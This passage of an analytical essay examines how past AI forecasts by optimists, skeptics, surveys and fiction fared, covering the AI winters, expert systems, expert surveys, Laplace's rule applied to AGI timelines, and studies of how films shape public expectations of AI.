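British government support for AI research soon ended at all but two universities, and the main American military funder also cut back. Historians often call this the first AI winter, a period when funding and interest fall after promises go unmet. The decline was uneven, and the AI researcher Nils Nilsson remembered the years from 1975 to 1985 as a boom. Bender points out that research on practical problems such as translation and planning continues during AI winters, often without the AI label.

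### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

The next boom came from expert systems, programs built on human specialists' rules. By the late 1980s DuPont had 100 in use and 500 more in development. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers that would reason from large stores of knowledge and talk with their users. The United States and Britain started their own programs in response.

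Researchers who remembered the 1970s worried that expectations were too high. Drew McDermott and other scientists warned their own field about this at a 1984 panel, which is where the term "AI winter" comes from. They were right, because the programs failed in unforeseen situations and were expensive to keep up to date. Companies had also bought special computers to run the programs, and these were soon matched by cheaper ordinary machines. The Fifth Generation project ended in the early 1990s, having produced fast parallel computers for logic programs but no machine that could hold a conversation.

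Muehlhauser thinks that most of the excitement about expert systems in the 1980s was about useful programs for narrow jobs, though skeptics often count the episode as a failed prediction of general intelligence. The evidence supports him. A search for forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992 found only three, all of which extrapolated the growth of computing power and had little to do with expert systems. The 1980s are therefore better evidence about how investors behave than about researchers' forecasts of AGI.

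### Radiologists, cars and code

In *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, Bouchard (2025) lists three recent failed forecasts: Geoffrey Hinton's about radiologists, car makers' about self-driving, and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's about programming. All three were too optimistic, but the original forecasts differ from the versions people repeat.

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said that people should "stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. He was extrapolating from neural networks' rapid progress at classifying photographs. Bouchard overstates the prediction, writing that Hinton expected AI to take over all radiology jobs by 2021.

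Regulators later approved hundreds of AI tools for reading scans, but in 2025 American hospitals were still hiring more radiologists. Most of the tools look for one or a few conditions, while a radiologist has to notice anything that might be wrong, decide which scan a patient needs and discuss the results with other doctors. Hinton said in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Following the advice to stop training radiologists would have caused a serious shortage.

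In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In April 2019 Elon Musk said he was "very confident" that Tesla would have robotaxis the next year, and spoke of more than a million of them. Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car. General Motors had stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, six months earlier. Waymo has carried the public in driverless cars since 2020, about three years after the date Brin predicted, but only in some cities.

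The forecasters had seen cars drive well for thousands of miles, but safety depends on events that are far rarer than that. If a car has a fatal accident with probability $p$ per mile, the chance of driving $n$ miles without one is about $e^{-pn}$. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles. To be 95 percent confident that a car is at least that safe, a company would need about

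$$n\approx\frac{3}{p}=300\text{ million miles}$$

without a death. An impressive demonstration is very weak evidence about such rare failures.

On March 10, 2025, Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90 percent of the code in three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He expected programmers to go on deciding what the code should do. In October 2025, Bouchard called the forecast "dead wrong," which it was for the software industry as a whole. Amodei replied that month that it had already come true inside Anthropic and at some of its customers.

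By December 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. The forecast was too early and too broad, but it was right about where programming at those companies was going, unlike a forecast that is still unfulfilled after thirty years. The percentage of code written by AI can also be misleading, since METR estimated that the overall speedup at Anthropic was only about 1.9 times.

### Predictions that machines would fail

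The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus is the best-known early skeptic, and people have misquoted him as badly as any optimist. In his 1965 RAND Corporation report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that no program could play even amateur chess, and that a ten-year-old beginner had beaten Newell and Simon's program. Two years later, a program called Mac Hack beat Dreyfus himself. AI researchers claimed that he had said computers would never play chess and that the loss proved him wrong. Dreyfus protested that he had only described the programs of the time.

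His argument still implied a limit on chess programs. He thought that a good player sees which part of the board matters before calculating anything, and that a program without this sense would have too many possible moves to consider. Deep Blue showed that a fast enough computer could win without it, by brute force.

Muehlhauser expected to find Dreyfus's report unconvincing, but after reading it he decided that its criticisms of 1960s AI were largely correct. Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer following explicit rules that people had written. Much of what he said still looks right about computers programmed that way, but not about digital computers in general, because researchers found other ways to program them.

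Forecasts about Go failed for a similar reason. In July 1997, two months after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might be a hundred years or even longer before a computer beat humans at Go. A Go player has about 250 legal moves to choose from, so looking four moves ahead means considering 2,600 times as many sequences as in chess, and nobody had a good rule for judging who was ahead. Hut was right that Deep Blue's method would not work, but AlphaGo learned which moves were promising from human games and from playing itself. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. In 2014, even Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, had guessed that a win over the top players might be ten years away.

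People have made similar mistakes about language models. In a 2022 interview, Yann LeCun said that no text explains what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within about a year, chatbots could explain what happens to the object. LeCun's example may have entered their training data, but they could also explain new versions of it.

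In October 2025, Bouchard argued that LLMs had made no novel scientific discovery, would surely fail at a video game they had never seen, and were unlikely to get much better at using computers soon because there was no huge collection of examples to train on. Within about a year, models had settled open problems in mathematics, scored highly on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games and become able to run errands on a computer. Bouchard's main forecast, that the chance of AGI by 2032 is well under 0.1 percent, has yet to be resolved. It assumes a demanding kind of AGI that learns from as few examples as a person does.

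Under the same post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected to that level of confidence. He wrote that in 2018 almost anyone would have called it extremely unlikely that an obscure method would pass doctoral exams in every field within seven years, yet language models had done it. Bouchard answered that a lot of progress in seven years is not necessarily enough to reach AGI. This is true, but it does not justify odds of less than one in a thousand.

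### Why the forecasts went wrong

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) uses Dartmouth and Dreyfus as two of its case studies and concludes that experts are generally overconfident. The optimists' overconfidence often came from what a 1982 article in *Fortune* called the "first-step fallacy," the assumption that a simple system that works is the first step toward a practical intelligent machine. Dostert's six rules are the clearest case, because a program that handles sixty chosen sentences has solved only the problems in those sentences, and a language contains many more.

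Early researchers also misjudged which abilities were difficult. Many believed that a program able to play great chess would contain the core of human thought, and they paid less attention to the everyday knowledge that any child has. Papert told *Life* that a computer needed a page of instructions to work out that "Mary had a little lamb" doesn't mean she had it for lunch. The article is unreliable, but the example is consistent with the trouble translation programs had. Self-driving cars and radiology tools later had the same difficulty with unusual situations.

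Optimists badly underestimated how much computing power and data they would need. In 1961 Minsky thought it possible, though doubtful, that an IBM 704 with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas. A 2015 smartphone was about 2.9 million times faster than the 704. In 1950 Turing predicted that by about 2000, a computer with a billion bits of memory could converse so well that the average judge would have at most a 70 percent chance of identifying it after five minutes. (Brooks misreports this as a 70 percent chance of fooling people.) A billion bits is about 125 megabytes. LeCun estimates that a language model may train on 60 terabytes of text, almost half a million times as much.

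Pessimists made the opposite mistake. They saw correctly that the methods of their day would not work, but assumed that more computing power and data would not lead to better ones. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, avoided both errors better than most. In 1961 he suggested that recognizing patterns and translating might require a new kind of computer, in which many components shared each function and no single part had a simple job, a fair description of a neural network. He thought machines smarter than people were a long way off, but warned in 1963 that forecasts of technology are usually too conservative, because people predict faster trains and overlook the airplane.

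## How far past forecasts can guide expectations

People remember the predictions that went spectacularly wrong, so famous predictions are a biased sample. Measuring how AI forecasters have done as a group requires collecting the forgotten ones too.

### Ninety-five forecasts and a misread column

Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, found 257 AI predictions published since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for machines with roughly human abilities. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analyzed those 95 after reducing each to a single year, for example by taking the midpoint of a range. The dates often differed by fifty years or more. The most common wait was 16 to 25 years, which appeared in 34 of the forecasts and fits the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. Predicting success at that distance suits forecasters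 because it makes the work sound relevant but leaves little chance that anyone will prove them wrong before they retire.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested a theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. The theory failed, as only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

The most often repeated result, that experts do no better than laypeople, relied on a mistake in classifying the forecasters. Armstrong and Sotala reported that 21 of 62 experts and 13 of 33 non-experts had predicted a wait of 16 to 25 years, and that the two groups' other answers were also similar. But AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, noticed that the published spreadsheet did not record who was an expert. One column listed how each forecaster had reached a date, with eight possible entries, including "causal model" and "expert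 authority." Exactly 62 rows contained "expert authority," which someone had apparently read as "expert." Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake.

As a result, Rodney Brooks, I. J. Good and three others counted as experts in some rows and as laypeople in others. Brad Darrach, the journalist behind the disputed *Life* article, counted as an expert.

Armstrong then sorted the forecasts by the forecaster's field. AGI researchers predicted a wait of 10 to 25 years in 54 percent of their forecasts, futurists in 47 percent, other AI researchers in 27 percent, and everyone else in 13 percent. Half of the forecasts in that last group were for more than 75 years away. The groups are small, and the differences between them don't show which group is more accurate. AGI researchers may know more, or they may have chosen their field because they were already optimistic about it.

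AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimated that optimism of this kind moves a group's median forecast about two decades earlier, and that predictions people volunteer in public run less than a decade earlier than survey answers. These estimates were rough, but the 1970s provide an example. In 1972, two years after the *Life* article, the British AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists, and 42 percent expected a wait of more than 50 years. Most of the others chose shorter periods, which have now passed.

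By 2012, 15 of the 95 forecasts had failed, and they had predicted waits for AGI similar to those in the rest. Armstrong and Sotala inferred that newer forecasts might share the errors of the old ones. They might, but the failures are weaker evidence of this than they seem, because a forecast that puts AGI too early fails when its date passes, while nobody can show that a forecast is too late until AGI arrives. Every failed forecast would therefore be too early, whether AGI was coming in 2028 or in 2128.

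A fairer test uses forecasts of things that machines have already done, because these can be shown to have been either too early or too late. Simon and Newell's forecast for chess was thirty years too early. Piet Hut suggested that Go might take a hundred years or more, but it took nineteen.

### What researchers answer in surveys

Surveys avoid part of the problem because they include people who would never volunteer a date. Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked researchers four times when there will be a 50 percent chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2059 in the 2022 survey, according to AI Impacts' *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a combined answer of 2047 for the third survey, which had 2,778 respondents. The fourth survey, taken in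 December 2024 but not published until September 2026, gave 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

The expected date moved 19 years earlier, and the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. If AI were always twenty years away, the wait would have stayed the same and the date would have moved later. Some of the change could be because different people answered each time. The 18-year wait is within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found to be so common, though the earlier estimate was much longer.

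The answers depend heavily on the wording. AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation:

| Survey taken | 50% date for every task | 50% date for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The forecast dates for the two should therefore be close together, but in the latest survey they were 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation, and the researchers who ran it do not know why. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains that automating all labor also requires economic deployment. But Grace, Korzekwa and colleagues, who ran the 2023 survey, reported when occupations would become "fully automatable," which concerns ability, not deployment. Perhaps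 "every task" makes people think of work on a computer, while "every occupation" reminds them of nurses and plumbers. Because of the gap, skeptics and optimists can both cite the same survey.

Survey results also depend on who answers. For the latest survey, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues, received 2,052 responses and analyzed 1,580. People at the leading AI companies, whose views may well differ, were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers and found that academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than company researchers were. Company researchers can see unreleased models, but many also have a financial stake in the outcome, so including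 more of them would not necessarily make the survey more accurate.

Skeptics often cite a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Voss reports that 76 percent of its 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is good evidence that doubts about scaling were common among researchers, not limited to a few well-known critics. But the question was about whether a particular method would work, so the answers don't show when respondents expected AGI to arrive.

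A newer survey shows that people can think AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough without thinking it is far off. From October 1 to 9, 2026, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had contributed to AI papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 52.4 percent thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. Yet 22.3 percent said AGI already existed, 24.3 percent expected it within two years, and 19.4 percent expected it in three to five. Those three groups add up to 66 percent, so at least 18 percent of the respondents must have thought that AGI required a breakthrough and also that it already existed or would arrive within five years.

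The Cybernews sample is small, and OpenAI released its hundreds of mathematical results partway through the period it covers. Cybernews also set a fairly low bar for AGI, defining it as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person.

A stricter definition gave a much later date in the spring. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists estimated when a system would outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events.

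Even those dates leave something out, because panelists gave them on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert put the chance of that at 80 percent. Someone who held both views would give AGI a

$$0.8\times0.5=40\%$$

chance by 2050, and would not reach even odds until the late 2050s. The same experts gave a 25 percent chance by 2039 on the same assumption, or about 20 percent without it. This is a late forecast, but it still gives AGI about one chance in five of arriving within 13 years.

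The institute asked whether most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. Questions about what a panel would say are easy to misreport. In 2025 the institute asked what share of the panel would say that the world of 2030 best matched a scenario of rapid progress, and the average answer was 23 percent. It first reported this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, but a panelist who thought rapid progress was nearly impossible might still expect 23 percent of the others to choose that scenario. The institute corrected its report after criticism on the forum page *Introducing LEAP*, but Wladawsky-Berger (2025) had already repeated the figure as the chance of rapid progress.

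### Scoring the skeptics

Brooks has made his forecasts easier to check than most skeptics have. On January 1, 2018, he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and he has graded them every year since. He predicted that many events would happen "no earlier than" a given date and marked some "not in my lifetime," by which he means not before 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judges that his predictions have held up pretty well, but that he was "a little too optimistic."

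The record on delivery robots supports him. He predicted that no laboratory would demonstrate a robot able to carry a package from a van to inside a front door before 2025. By January 2026 nobody had, and he doubted that anyone would use such robots this decade. He had also hoped that conversational programs with a long-term memory would be in use by 2025, but later judged this too optimistic as well.

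Some of his grades are generous. In 2018 he predicted that the next big thing "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts the arrival of LLMs in 2023 as a success. But LLMs are deep learning, as his own account of how they work makes clear, and he admits he had no idea they would be the next big thing. "No earlier than" predictions are also easier to get right than exact dates, because they fail only if something happens too soon. Someone who made them about every difficult technology would score well as long as most of those technologies developed slowly.

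Of the developments he failed to foresee, Brooks finds the growth in SpaceX's Falcon 9 launches the most surprising. The rocket had launched 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026, a growth rate of 38 percent a year. Brooks had made no specific prediction about it. Falcon 9 is an exception to his warning about slow deployment, but it needed only one company to change its habits, whereas adopting AI at work needs millions of companies to change theirs.

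Brooks published that scorecard before the year's results in mathematics, and his table contains nothing about proving theorems. Other people did make forecasts about mathematics, and most expected progress to come later than it did. Days before Levent Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the central estimate on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, was that the question would be settled in 2035. A month earlier, Terence Tao had suggested 2050. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, reports both forecasts and adds that in September 2024 Gary Marcus had accused an OpenAI employee of "misleading" the public by suggesting that AI might one day solve it. Häggström, a mathematician who expects AI to advance very fast, was also surprised.

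In Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, Tao predicted that within a few years AI would work through the literature and settle thousands of conjectures, a few of them high-profile. That is a fair description of OpenAI's October release. But he did not foresee that AI would help with the hardest problem so soon.

A median of 2035 also leaves a 50 percent chance of an earlier proof, so the proof does not by itself show that the Metaculus estimate was unreasonable. But other forecasts erred in the same direction. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, asked experts about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040. If the chance were the same every year, it would be

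$$1-0.4^{1/15}\approx 6\%$$

a year. It happened within about a year, and more than once. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the flow of fluids, in September 2026, two months before the Riemann proof. According to Wladawsky-Berger, the most optimistic quarter of the experts gave 81 percent by 2040, which corresponds to about 10 percent a year. The least optimistic quarter gave 30 percent, or about 2 percent a year.

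One response is that the Riemann hypothesis must have been easier than people thought. Häggström quotes Nate Soares, who works on the dangers of AI and accepts this, but replies that finding much better AI methods may be easier than people think too. This does not show that better methods are near, but nobody can date a discovery without knowing how hard it is, and experts had misjudged how hard the Riemann hypothesis was for AI.

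In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala distinguished progress that takes hard work and money, which people can schedule fairly well, from progress that needs a new insight, which is hard to predict. Their example of the second kind was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though they thought the problem's age hinted that no proof was about to appear. Skeptics often say that AGI needs insights nobody has had yet. They may be right, but that makes it hard to predict either that AGI will arrive soon or that it is decades away.

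### Seventy years without success

Some skeptics base their argument on how long people have been trying to build generally intelligent machines, not on past forecasts. Those attempts date back to the Dartmouth meeting of 1956. These skeptics say that nobody has succeeded since then, so success next year is unlikely.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for such cases in the eighteenth century. Suppose that something has the same unknown chance of happening every year, and that before the first year every possible value of that chance seems equally likely. After $n$ years without success, the chance of success in the next year is

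$$\frac{1}{n+2}$$

The chance of failing again is therefore $(n+1)/(n+2)$, and the chance of failing in the year after that is $(n+2)/(n+3)$. When these fractions are multiplied together, most of the terms cancel, and the chance of at least one success within $m$ years is

$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

After 70 years without AGI, the chance of developing it within the next 20 is $20/91$, or 22 percent. The chance does not reach 50 percent until 2097, 71 years from now.

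This is a reasonable argument for a late date, but not for near certainty. The same rule gives a 12 percent chance for the next ten years and about 8 percent for the next six. Bouchard's figure of well under 0.1 percent by 2032 therefore needs other support, such as a specific reason to think current methods cannot work.

The rule would also have produced poor forecasts in the past. In 1957, after one year of failure, it would have given a chance of $20/22$, or 91 percent, that AGI would arrive within 20 years, which is at least as rash as any of Simon's forecasts. The estimate is so high because the rule assumes a 50 percent chance of success in the first year. If we start from a first-year chance of 1 in 100 instead, and adjust the formula to match, the chance for the next 20 years falls from 22 percent to about 11 percent.

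A larger problem is that the rule treats all years alike. A year of research in 1960, on a machine far weaker than a phone, counts as much as a year in 2026. If AGI depends mainly on computing power, it makes more sense to count increases in computing. The amount of arithmetic used to train the largest neural networks has grown by roughly twenty factors of ten since Rosenblatt's perceptron. If we treat each factor of ten as one attempt, there have been 20 failures. Suppose that the amount goes on growing fourfold each year. The next decade would then bring six more attempts, and the chance of success would be

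$$\frac{6}{20+6+1}\approx22\%$$

Counting computing power this way gives the same chance for the next ten years as counting years gives for the next twenty. But if shortages of chips and electricity limited the growth in computing power to two factors of ten in the decade, the chance would be $2/23$, or 9 percent, lower than the 12 percent from counting years.

One could also count every calculation as a separate attempt. If the amount of computing doubles each year, the next year contains about as many calculations as all the earlier years together, so the chance of success within a year is about 50 percent. This method would have given the same 50 percent in every year of the doubling, which makes it hard to believe now. Counting each tenfold increase in computing as an attempt avoids that problem, but there is no evidence in the record that this is the right unit. *Artificial General Intelligence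 Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that forecasters who build more detailed models from trends in computing mostly get dates in the 2030s. They too have to assume how much computing will be enough.

Counting the years a problem has gone unsolved can miss changes in the tools available to solve it, as the Riemann hypothesis shows. Bernhard Riemann published it in 1859. By the end of 2025 mathematicians had gone 166 years without a proof, so Laplace's rule gave a chance of $1/168$, or 0.6 percent, for 2026. One unlikely success does not refute the rule, since some old problems are bound to be solved eventually. But for nearly all of those 166 years, nobody had an AI system that could help, so the failures were strong evidence of how hard the problem was for people working alone but very weak evidence of how hard it would be for Alpöge and Claude.

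### What earlier mistakes justify

Early researchers said twenty years and were still wrong after sixty. Multiplying today's forecasts by at least three to correct for this would be sensible if the same people were making the same kind of forecast by the same method. But today's forecasters are mostly different people, and they have measurements that Simon and Minsky lacked. Tripling would also have made the forecasts of the Riemann proof much worse.

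Past mistakes justify distrusting confident dates from people who give little reason for them, and adjusting enthusiasts' forecasts to later dates. If AI Impacts is roughly right about optimism in the field, a median of 2030 from a group that chose to work on AGI might correspond to about 2050 from a less optimistic group. But this correction doesn't apply to measured trends, which can fail for other reasons, and it isn't evidence for a skeptic's own date.

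Past forecasts are therefore better evidence for wide uncertainty than for a late arrival. Armstrong and Sotala reached much the same conclusion. The misread column does not affect their conclusion, which rests on how much the forecasts disagree and how little feedback forecasters get. Experts predict best when they soon learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do every day, but someone who predicts AGI in 2050 may wait decades to find out.

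Shorter-term forecasts can supply some of that feedback. By METR's measure, the best model on April 20, 2026 could complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a person 1.5 hours. The median expert in a Forecasting Research Institute survey expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos. Recent forecasts for software and mathematics have mostly been too late, while even Brooks was too optimistic about household robots. Someone correcting for these errors should expect progress in software and mathematics sooner than forecast, and household robots later. The effect on a date for AGI depends on whether the definition includes physical tasks, such as carrying a package up the stairs.

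## How fiction shapes what people expect of AI

Far more people have seen a film about a thinking machine than have read a survey of AI researchers, and some skeptics believe that films explain much of why people expect AGI soon. Bender argues that science fiction shapes the public's imagination, and that technologists take advantage of this when they talk earnestly about thinking machines. In May 2024, for example, OpenAI demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that could hold a spoken conversation, and Sam Altman posted "her," the title of a film about a man who falls in love with a talking computer program.

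Hardly anyone has tested whether films change the dates people expect. Even if they do, it doesn't follow that the dates are wrong.

### Five stories and their dates

The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which a factory makes artificial workers from a substance that behaves like living matter. The workers rebel and kill every human but one. In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL 9000 runs a spaceship and kills most of its crew. The replicants in *Blade Runner* are manufactured people who do dangerous work on other planets, and one of them kills the man who designed him. Skynet, in the *Terminator* films, is a military computer network that starts a nuclear war. Samantha, the program in *Her*, harms nobody, but she outgrows human company and leaves.

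| Story | Released | Machine | Date in the story | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* | 1920 | Robots | 1932 (discovery of the substance) | 12 |
| *2001* | 1968 | HAL 9000 | 1992 (HAL begins operating) | 24 |
| *Blade Runner* | 1982 | Replicants | 2019 | 37 |
| *Terminator 2* | 1991 | Skynet | 1997 | 6 |
| *Her* | 2013 | Samantha | Not stated; often taken as 2025 | About 12 |

All five dates have passed. *Her* came closest, since by 2025 people could talk to a chatbot about almost anything, and some had grown attached to one. The median wait in the table is 12 years, shorter than the 16 to 25 years most common among published forecasts. But five famous stories are not a fair sample, and writers have reasons other than evidence for choosing a near date. Audiences like a future they can recognize. After 1997 passed, the makers of *Terminator 3* moved Skynet's attack to 2004 so that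 the series could continue.

AI researchers also had some influence on the date in *2001*. Kubrick consulted Marvin Minsky about what computers might be like by then, and I. J. Good advised on the film too. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name, Minsky and Good show in the 1980s how to grow neural networks automatically, which makes HAL possible. In reality, Minsky and Papert published a discouraging book about neural networks the year after the film came out. Still, Minsky's 1967 forecast roughly implied a machine like HAL in the 1990s. Anyone who took a date from the film was therefore taking it partly from an expert, and skeptics who say that fiction inspired the experts' forecasts have to allow that experts also influenced the fiction.

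### Bodies, inventors and revolts

The stories also shape what people think AI will look like and how it will arrive. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, published in 2018, drew on four workshops with more than 150 experts and found that fictional AI usually has a humanlike body, as the golden servants in Homer's *Iliad* already did. This is partly because people take themselves as the model of an intelligent being. Writers also imagine machines doing human jobs, and film and television need actors to play them. Some fictional AIs have no humanlike body, such as the mainframe computer in Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*.

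In most of these stories, a machine can walk across a room long before it can do anything as difficult as advanced mathematics. Real AI developed in the opposite order, and helped prove the Riemann hypothesis before any robot could reliably carry a package from a van into a house. Someone who expects AI to look like a robot may therefore miss how capable it has become.

Machines in films also tend to come from one inventor and to wake up suddenly. In *Terminator 2*, the engineer Miles Dyson develops the technology behind Skynet from a piece of a robot from the future. Skynet begins operating on August 4, 1997, and becomes self-aware 25 days later, at 2:14 in the morning. Companies with thousands of employees build real models and release them in a series of versions. METR's measurements show abilities growing quickly but without a single moment of awakening. A viewer waiting for such a moment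 could conclude from its absence that nothing important has happened.

Revolt is common partly because stories need conflict, and the Royal Society notes that engaging utopias are notoriously hard to write. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works, some of them nonfiction, and found four hopes, each with a matching fear: people hope to live much longer but fear losing their identity; they hope for a life without work but fear becoming useless; they hope that machines will satisfy their desires but fear that people will stop needing one another; and they hope that AI will give them power over their enemies but fear that it will turn on them. None of these eight themes is about when AI will arrive, so people's expectations about timing must come from elsewhere.

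### How a film could change a forecast

Psychologists have long known that people judge an event to be more likely if examples of it come to mind easily, and a film can provide a vivid example of something that has never happened. *The Acceptability of AI-Driven Resource Signposting to Young People* describes interviews about a modest feature of a mental health app, which would use AI to point users to helpful material. One participant reported "mixed feelings about AI probably because I saw the Mission Impossible movie," in which an AI called the Entity threatens the world.

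People may also treat a story as a source of information, especially on subjects they know little about. *Learning From Fiction* (2009) argues that fiction can affect which developments people think most likely and how much weight they give to different risks. Viewers know that Skynet is invented, but they may still believe that a computer network could become self-aware within weeks of being turned on, because they can easily remember the idea and forget that it came from a screenwriter.

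Viewers may also compare real AI systems with the ones in films. Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, found that 77 percent of Americans considered self-driving cars to be AI, but only 47 percent said the same of systems that recommend films and products. They also cite a survey in which 88 percent of respondents believed that robots already perform surgery on their own in the United States, although a surgeon has to be present and involved. If films cause these mistakes, they lead people to overlook ordinary AI and to overestimate how independently impressive machines work.

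Some of these mechanisms make AGI seem closer, and others make it seem further away. A viewer who has seen a dozen convincing robots on screen may think real ones must be close, while another who remembers that the year 2001 passed without HAL may decide that AGI is a fantasy. Films can also make a serious risk sound silly, because anyone who raises it seems to be describing the plot of *The Terminator*. The academics interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* worried that stories about superintelligence distract the public from problems AI is causing now.

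### What studies of audiences found

*Scary Robots*, by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, reports the best-known British survey about AI, which had 1,078 participants. Of these, 622 answered a question about how they would describe AI to a friend. A quarter of those who answered mentioned robots, while 42 percent gave a reasonable description of computers doing things such as learning or making decisions. Only 14 people mentioned fiction, too few to support any conclusion about its influence. Nor is the low number good evidence that fiction had no effect, because people often don't know where their ideas came from.

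The researchers also presented eight statements based on the hopes and fears that Cave and Dihal had identified. The one labeled "uprising" was "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us," which someone could accept without imagining a rebellion. Thirty percent of the British respondents thought it was likely to come true, and 16 percent thought it unlikely. Between 20 and 23 percent of each age group expected it to affect them within their lifetime.

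Of people with more education and higher incomes, 47 percent had heard of the idea of an AI uprising, compared with 39 percent of those with less education and lower incomes. This is hard to reconcile with a simple account of media influence, because British tabloids often illustrate stories about AI with pictures of the Terminator, and the researchers associate tabloids with the second group.

Nader and colleagues looked for the influence of entertainment more directly by surveying 1,222 Americans in the spring of 2020 about their beliefs about AI and where they got their information. People who learned about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to believe that it could take over the world. They were somewhat more likely to believe that it could replace human jobs, but so were people who learned about AI from the news.

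Beliefs varied more with how realistic people thought AI was in films and games:

| | Thought fictional AI realistic | Thought it unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| Could have an affectionate relationship with an AI | 42% | 15% |
| AI could take over the world | 24% | 19% |
| AI could replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |

These percentages come from the published counts and leave out people who gave neutral answers. The difference on whether AI will take over the world is small enough that chance could explain it in groups of this size, although Nader and colleagues report a significant relationship. The difference on relationships is much larger, but the survey can't show what caused it. *Her* may have persuaded people that they could love a machine, or people who already thought so may have found the film realistic.

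Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter ran an experiment, which is a better way to separate cause from effect. As they explain in Good Authority, campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons call them "killer robots," and opponents accuse the campaigners of using films to frighten the public. Young and Carpenter asked 1,000 Americans about these weapons, sometimes using the phrase "killer robots." They first asked half of the participants which science fiction films and series they had seen, to bring those stories to mind. They asked the other half afterward.

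Neither the phrase nor the reminder had a significant effect across the whole sample. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the most devoted viewers were even more opposed if they had answered the film questions first. The comparison between heavy and light viewers has the same weakness as Nader's survey, because people chose for themselves how much to watch. The effect of the reminder on devoted viewers is stronger evidence of influence, but it appeared only in a small part of the sample and needs to be replicated. When participants explained their views in their own words, few mentioned fiction and most gave moral or military reasons.

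Carpenter concluded that people fear killer robots because such robots are frightening, whatever anyone calls them. The weapons expert Paul Scharre, quoted in ICDS (2018), wondered whether people would fear autonomous weapons at all if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films. The experiment could not test this, because nearly everyone in it had grown up with those films. It shows only that mentioning killer robots changes few minds today.

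None of these studies measured whether fiction changes the date by which people expect human-level AI.

### When the public expects human-level AI

If films lead people to expect AGI sooner, the public should expect it earlier than researchers do, since researchers have other information. This has often been true in the United States. Nader and colleagues cite a 2019 report in which Americans gave a 54 percent chance that within ten years machines would do almost all economically important tasks better than a typical person. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave 2061 as the date for a comparable but stricter milestone.

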